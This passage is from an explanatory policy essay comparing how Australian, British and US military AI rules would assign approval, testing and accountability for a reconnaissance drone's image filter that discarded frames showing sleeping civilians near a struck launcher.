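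All of these audits need tiles that the platform would otherwise delete, but it doesn't have to keep every one. Before deletion, the software can save a random one in a hundred of the discarded tiles, whatever their scores, along with those just below the threshold. The auditor's instructions have to cover more than the software's own list of labels, because an auditor asked only about vehicles would mark a tile showing nine people asleep under an awning as correctly discarded.

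## Approval, testing and named officers

An audit of discarded tiles is useful only if someone has the authority to order it and the duty to act on the result. Australia, Britain and the United States all have rules on military AI that could give someone that authority and duty. The filter over the yard, which had no label for people, is a good test of those rules because it flew on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, and rules written for weapons may not cover it.

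### Software with no weapon attached

Britain's rules cover the yard filter most clearly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) lists examples of software within its scope. The first is software that detects, recognizes and identifies objects in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which describes the filter almost exactly.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) covers AI that processes sensor data at the point of collection because it applies to all AI for defence use, in combat and support work, from research to decommissioning. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, follows its own framework, so a filter that sorts radio intercepts for the directorate would come under different rules from one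 that sorts pictures for the army.

The main American rule on military autonomy is about weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes unarmed platforms, and it also excludes systems that aren't weapon systems. Nobody has to approve the yard filter under this directive, even if all its reports go to a missile battery. If the army moved the same filter to an armed drone, the directive would apply:

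| Where the filter runs | What the directive calls it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone | Outside the directive | Nothing |
| Armed drone whose operator picks each target | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Testing and legal review |
| Armed drone that picks and attacks targets itself | Autonomous weapon system | The same, plus approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding |

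Some defensive and non-lethal weapons in the last row don't need the senior approvals, and the deputy defence secretary can waive those approvals when there is an urgent military need.

Under the directive, software that identifies possible targets and shows them to an operator is semi-autonomous if the operator still decides which ones to attack. The commander in the yard case did make that decision, but the launcher appeared to have nobody near it because the filter had removed the nine sleepers from her view. Because the definition depends on who makes the final choice, it doesn't distinguish her from a commander who could see them.

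Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update. An update would help with this filter only if it also changed the exclusion of unarmed platforms.

None of the three sets of rules clearly covers the drone's recorder. Australia uses an international definition of an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Britain describes AI as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. The recorder, which overwrites its oldest file after 20 minutes, does neither, yet it determines whether anyone can check the filter's work. JSP 936 comes closest to covering the recorder because it recommends judging AI as part of the wider system. A British team that followed this advice would have to consider the recorder, but the team could also read the document as covering only the filter.

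### Who has to sign

Australia's policy requires an AI capability to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who is responsible for it at the current stage of its life cycle. Examples include capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. When the capability moves to another stage, such as from acquisition into service, the officials must document the transfer of responsibility. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer must document the technology's risks and limitations, accept them, and communicate them to the successor.

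If officials follow this rule, someone has to sign a document stating that the filter doesn't label people. The commander needed that warning, but the policy sends it to the next Accountable Officer instead of her. That officer must make sure users are trained and supported, but a commander in another brigade who only receives the filter's reports may not count as a user.

The officer can delegate authority but remains accountable, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Other officials still answer for their own contributions. The contractor's engineers aren't defence officials, so in practice the official who accepted the software is accountable under the policy for their choices.

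The scope of each officer's responsibility is less clear. The "capability" could be the filter, the drone or the whole surveillance system, and an officer responsible for the whole system might have to sign for hundreds of programs. Frequent retraining adds another difficulty because it puts the same capability at two stages of its life at once. If engineers replace the model every six days, one version is in service while the next is in development. The most workable reading is that the officer responsible for the version in service signs for each replacement before it enters service.

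The policy also requires a "clear chain of custody" for the AI technology. This requirement does not cover footage, so an Australian drone could meet it while overwriting its video every 20 minutes.

In British defence, the level of approval for each use of AI depends on its ethical risk, which a team rates by likelihood and impact. The military command or agency concerned can handle minor and moderate risks, while major risks need oversight at the level of the whole defence ministry. Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

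The rating depends on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the filter loses the people in 10 of 100 scenes, and the team expects an analyst with the full frame to catch 95 percent of those losses. The remaining rate is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or one scene in 200. If the recorder has overwritten the frame before the analyst asks for it, the rate is one in 10 again. A filter could therefore get a low rating, and a relatively junior approver, because of a check that nobody can carry out.

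JSP 936 has a better safeguard earlier in the process: the team must identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians, and assess the effect on each group. A team that did this honestly for a filter used over towns would find it hard to overlook people who live near launchers.

Each major defence organization must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that it has suitable procedures. When software moves from development to use, this officer also makes sure that the receiving organization has people accountable for it. The officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. The same officer, or a delegate, must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. If Britain borrowed the yard filter from the United States, a British official might be the first person required by any AI rule to examine it.

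The American directive does not require any official to sign an approval for a filter on an unarmed drone. The Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020, which the directive reproduces, make its personnel responsible for the AI they develop and use, but do not designate anyone to sign for it. Signing the purchase contract or ordering the flight does not show that a person knew what the filter deletes.

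A newer Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, covers part of the engineers' work. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes, and a person must approve such changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. These records could help an investigator who suspects a programming error. However, the yard filter's code worked as its engineers intended, and the harm came from a list of labels that people had drawn up.

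### Testing, and testing again

JSP 936 has the most detailed testing rules of the three. It separates what a team "must" do from what it "should" do, and much of the testing falls under "must". The team has to test the software across the conditions it is designed for, including realistic edge cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them. For a filter, the safe response to an unfamiliar tile is usually to keep it. The team also has to hold back separate data for other people to use in a final check.

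The directive leaves the amount of testing to the team, which must reach a level of confidence that suits the risk. Suppose the team wants to be 95 percent confident that the filter loses the people in no more than one scene in 100. If it loses nobody in *n* independent scenes, the team needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* = 299. If the filter fails once, the team needs 473 scenes, and for a limit of one in 1,000 it needs nearly 3,000 without a failure. The scenes also have to resemble the places where the drone will fly. Three hundred car parks at noon would prove very little about sleepers under a striped awning.

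Where AI replaces a person, JSP 936 allows the team to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This is reasonable, but the result depends on what the team counts. If it counts only the launchers found, the filter may look better than an analyst, even though the analyst might also have reported the sleepers.

After an update, a British team must test the software's old behaviour as well as the new, in case retraining has impaired what it could already do. The team must also repeat the ethical assessment if a change in scope or output suggests a different level of risk. When the use changes, it must check again who controls the system and who is accountable for it. An army that began using reconnaissance reports for strikes would therefore have to go back to its approvers, but it would do so only if someone noticed that the use had changed.

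For the weapons it covers, the American directive also requires realistic trials against opponents who adapt, and new tests after any change to make sure that critical safety features still work. Before development of an autonomous weapon begins, the three officials must verify that its design and planned use take account of "risks to non-targets". Someone should have checked this in the yard case, but the directive did not require it, because the filter is in the first row of the table and the requirement applies only to weapons in the last row.

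The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a contractor from quietly sending the drones a new version of the filter. The memorandum doesn't specify which official approves the change or what the contractor must disclose about it.

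Australia's much shorter policy requires "robust" testing, reviews after incidents, and controls at every stage of a system's life in proportion to the possible consequences. It sets no specific test for updates. It also requires that people be able to trace how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs, which is difficult for a filter that deletes most of its input.

For the main decisions in the yard case, the three sets of AI rules assign responsibility roughly like this:

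| Decision | Australia | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the filter no label for people | Accountable Officer who accepted this limitation | Team that assessed the effect on civilians, and whoever approved the risk | Nobody specific |
| Overwriting the video after 20 minutes | Nobody specific | Nobody specific, unless the team treats it as part of the system | Nobody specific |
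| Putting a retrained version into service | Accountable Officer, though possibly not the same one each time | Team must retest, and seek approval again if the risk has changed | The government must approve a contractor's change, but no particular official has to |
| Using the reports to approve strikes | Accountable Officer must ensure suitable human control | Officials must check again who is in control and who answers | Nobody specific |

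In all three countries, commanders keep their duties under the law of armed conflict, regardless of what the AI rules leave out. The second row is the weakest in every country.

### The order to rewrite the American directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the only firm basis for comparison.

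Another order in the memorandum may matter more for an unarmed filter. It calls for a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. The policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and it could finally make someone responsible for the filter. It is also unclear whether this policy has been issued. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due by 3 October, but the memorandum allows officials to withhold them from publication.

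NSPM-11 also makes commanders and agency heads answerable "at every level of command", in a passage about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. The passage would apply to a filter used to spy on American protesters, but it gives commanders no new duty towards civilians in other countries.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's emphasis on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. It suggests that the new directive may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy while keeping human control over lethal systems. This is speculation, and the 2023 directive already applies almost no rules to unarmed drones.

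Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the order a week after the president signed it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the dangers. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might provoke such incidents to make host countries restrict American bases.

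Two of his six questions go beyond the directive. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire resulting from recommendations by decision-support software, and which staff were working on civilian harm from such software. Both questions would cover the yard filter if the targeting staff relied on it. He requested answers by 26 June.

The case for faster fielding is also serious. Hegseth argued on 30 September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Delay can also kill people, because a convoy whose new filter spends a year in review has to travel with an older one or none.

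Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and a programme called Project Agincourt is to set it up by October 2027. Its two leaders promise in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems grow, and that nobody will declare a system "ready on paper".

They have a good point. The anomaly detector on Φsat-2 passed its functional test but failed on real pictures. But combat performance is a poor way to judge what a filter discards. The strike on the yard destroyed a real launcher, so it would probably count as a success for the filter, and nobody would have the footage to correct that score. On this measure, a filter that discards footage of civilians could easily score higher than one that keeps it and sends more data.

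The organizers of an exercise could avoid this with little effort by putting people beside some of the dummy launchers, recording everything, and counting how often those people appear in the reports.

It therefore matters who designs the exercises. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the office behind the project can already influence testing priorities as well as funding and procurement. An office whose task is to speed up adoption has less reason than most to look for errors that nobody has complained about. The work is moving quickly, and by early December the project's leaders had set further deadlines, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

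Congress could write its own requirements into law, which the Pentagon could not change by memorandum. Such requirements usually go in the annual defence authorization bill, and the fiscal 2027 bill was still pending in mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Any bill on military autonomy that hasn't become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The new chairs can then hold hearings on questions like Gallego's, whereas a single senator is mostly limited to writing letters.

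### Who outside can look

Australia's policy lists several outside oversight bodies. Parliamentary committees can question the department, and the Auditor-General can examine its performance. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees the defence intelligence agencies and in 2024 published a preliminary inquiry into their use of AI. The Inspector-General could investigate the yard filter if one of those agencies ran it, but if an army battalion did, the families would depend mainly on a committee or the Auditor-General deciding to look into it.

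In Britain, the chain set out in JSP 936 stays inside the Ministry of Defence. Each organization's board sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. JSP 936 recommends an independent check for large or risky projects but doesn't require one. An advisory panel that includes academics, companies and critics has reviewed draft policy and some real cases, but it doesn't approve or inspect individual systems.

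The American directive creates a working group to help the senior officials, but only federal employees and serving military personnel can belong to it. NSPM-11 expressly gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court.

International agreements add little to the controls on this filter. Australia describes its policy as a way to carry out the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI and two documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the 2023 call to action and the 2024 blueprint. These are political commitments, and none of them provides for drone inspections. They apply to an Australian filter because the department built them into a policy that covers all its AI. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, in which Britain takes part, focus on weapons, so software that only writes reports is at best marginal to them.

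### What officials have actually done

Teams may not yet be performing all the duties set out in JSP 936. Its cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools it relies on are still in development. The note tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will.

Britain has at least published its progress, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). By October 2025 it had nominated senior officers in 17 organizations, including the army, the navy and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The report names the organizations but not the officers, so a bereaved family could learn from it that the army has such an officer, but not who that is.

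The report describes the work as being at a "formative stage". Over half of the organizations had introduced ethics guidance and training. All of them called for more qualified people, and this shortage was the biggest problem they reported. Some also lacked consistent contract terms, and the contract often determines whether the army can test a filter.

It also explains that the senior officers don't test or certify AI systems and aren't responsible for the assurance of any particular one. This is sensible, since one officer could hardly inspect every program in the army. But an investigator who wants to know who checked the yard filter would have to ask the project team, because the senior officer could show only that the team had a procedure to follow.

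The ministry concludes that its governance matches its level of AI activity. That may well be true, but the report is the ministry's summary of statements by its own organizations. It doesn't include the number of systems they assessed, the number they sent back or stopped, or any error rates. Publishing the first two figures would reveal very little to an enemy and would show whether the officers ever reject a system.

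Less evidence is available for Australia. The policy describes what officials must do, but the Defence AI Centre still has to develop ways to monitor compliance. Outsiders can't yet tell how many Accountable Officers have signed for a sensor filter, or whether any have recorded what it leaves out.

The Pentagon is supposed to document each decision that a weapon doesn't need senior review. An investigator could ask for these records, but the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish them. It also doesn't require such a record for the software that filters sensor data on an unarmed drone.
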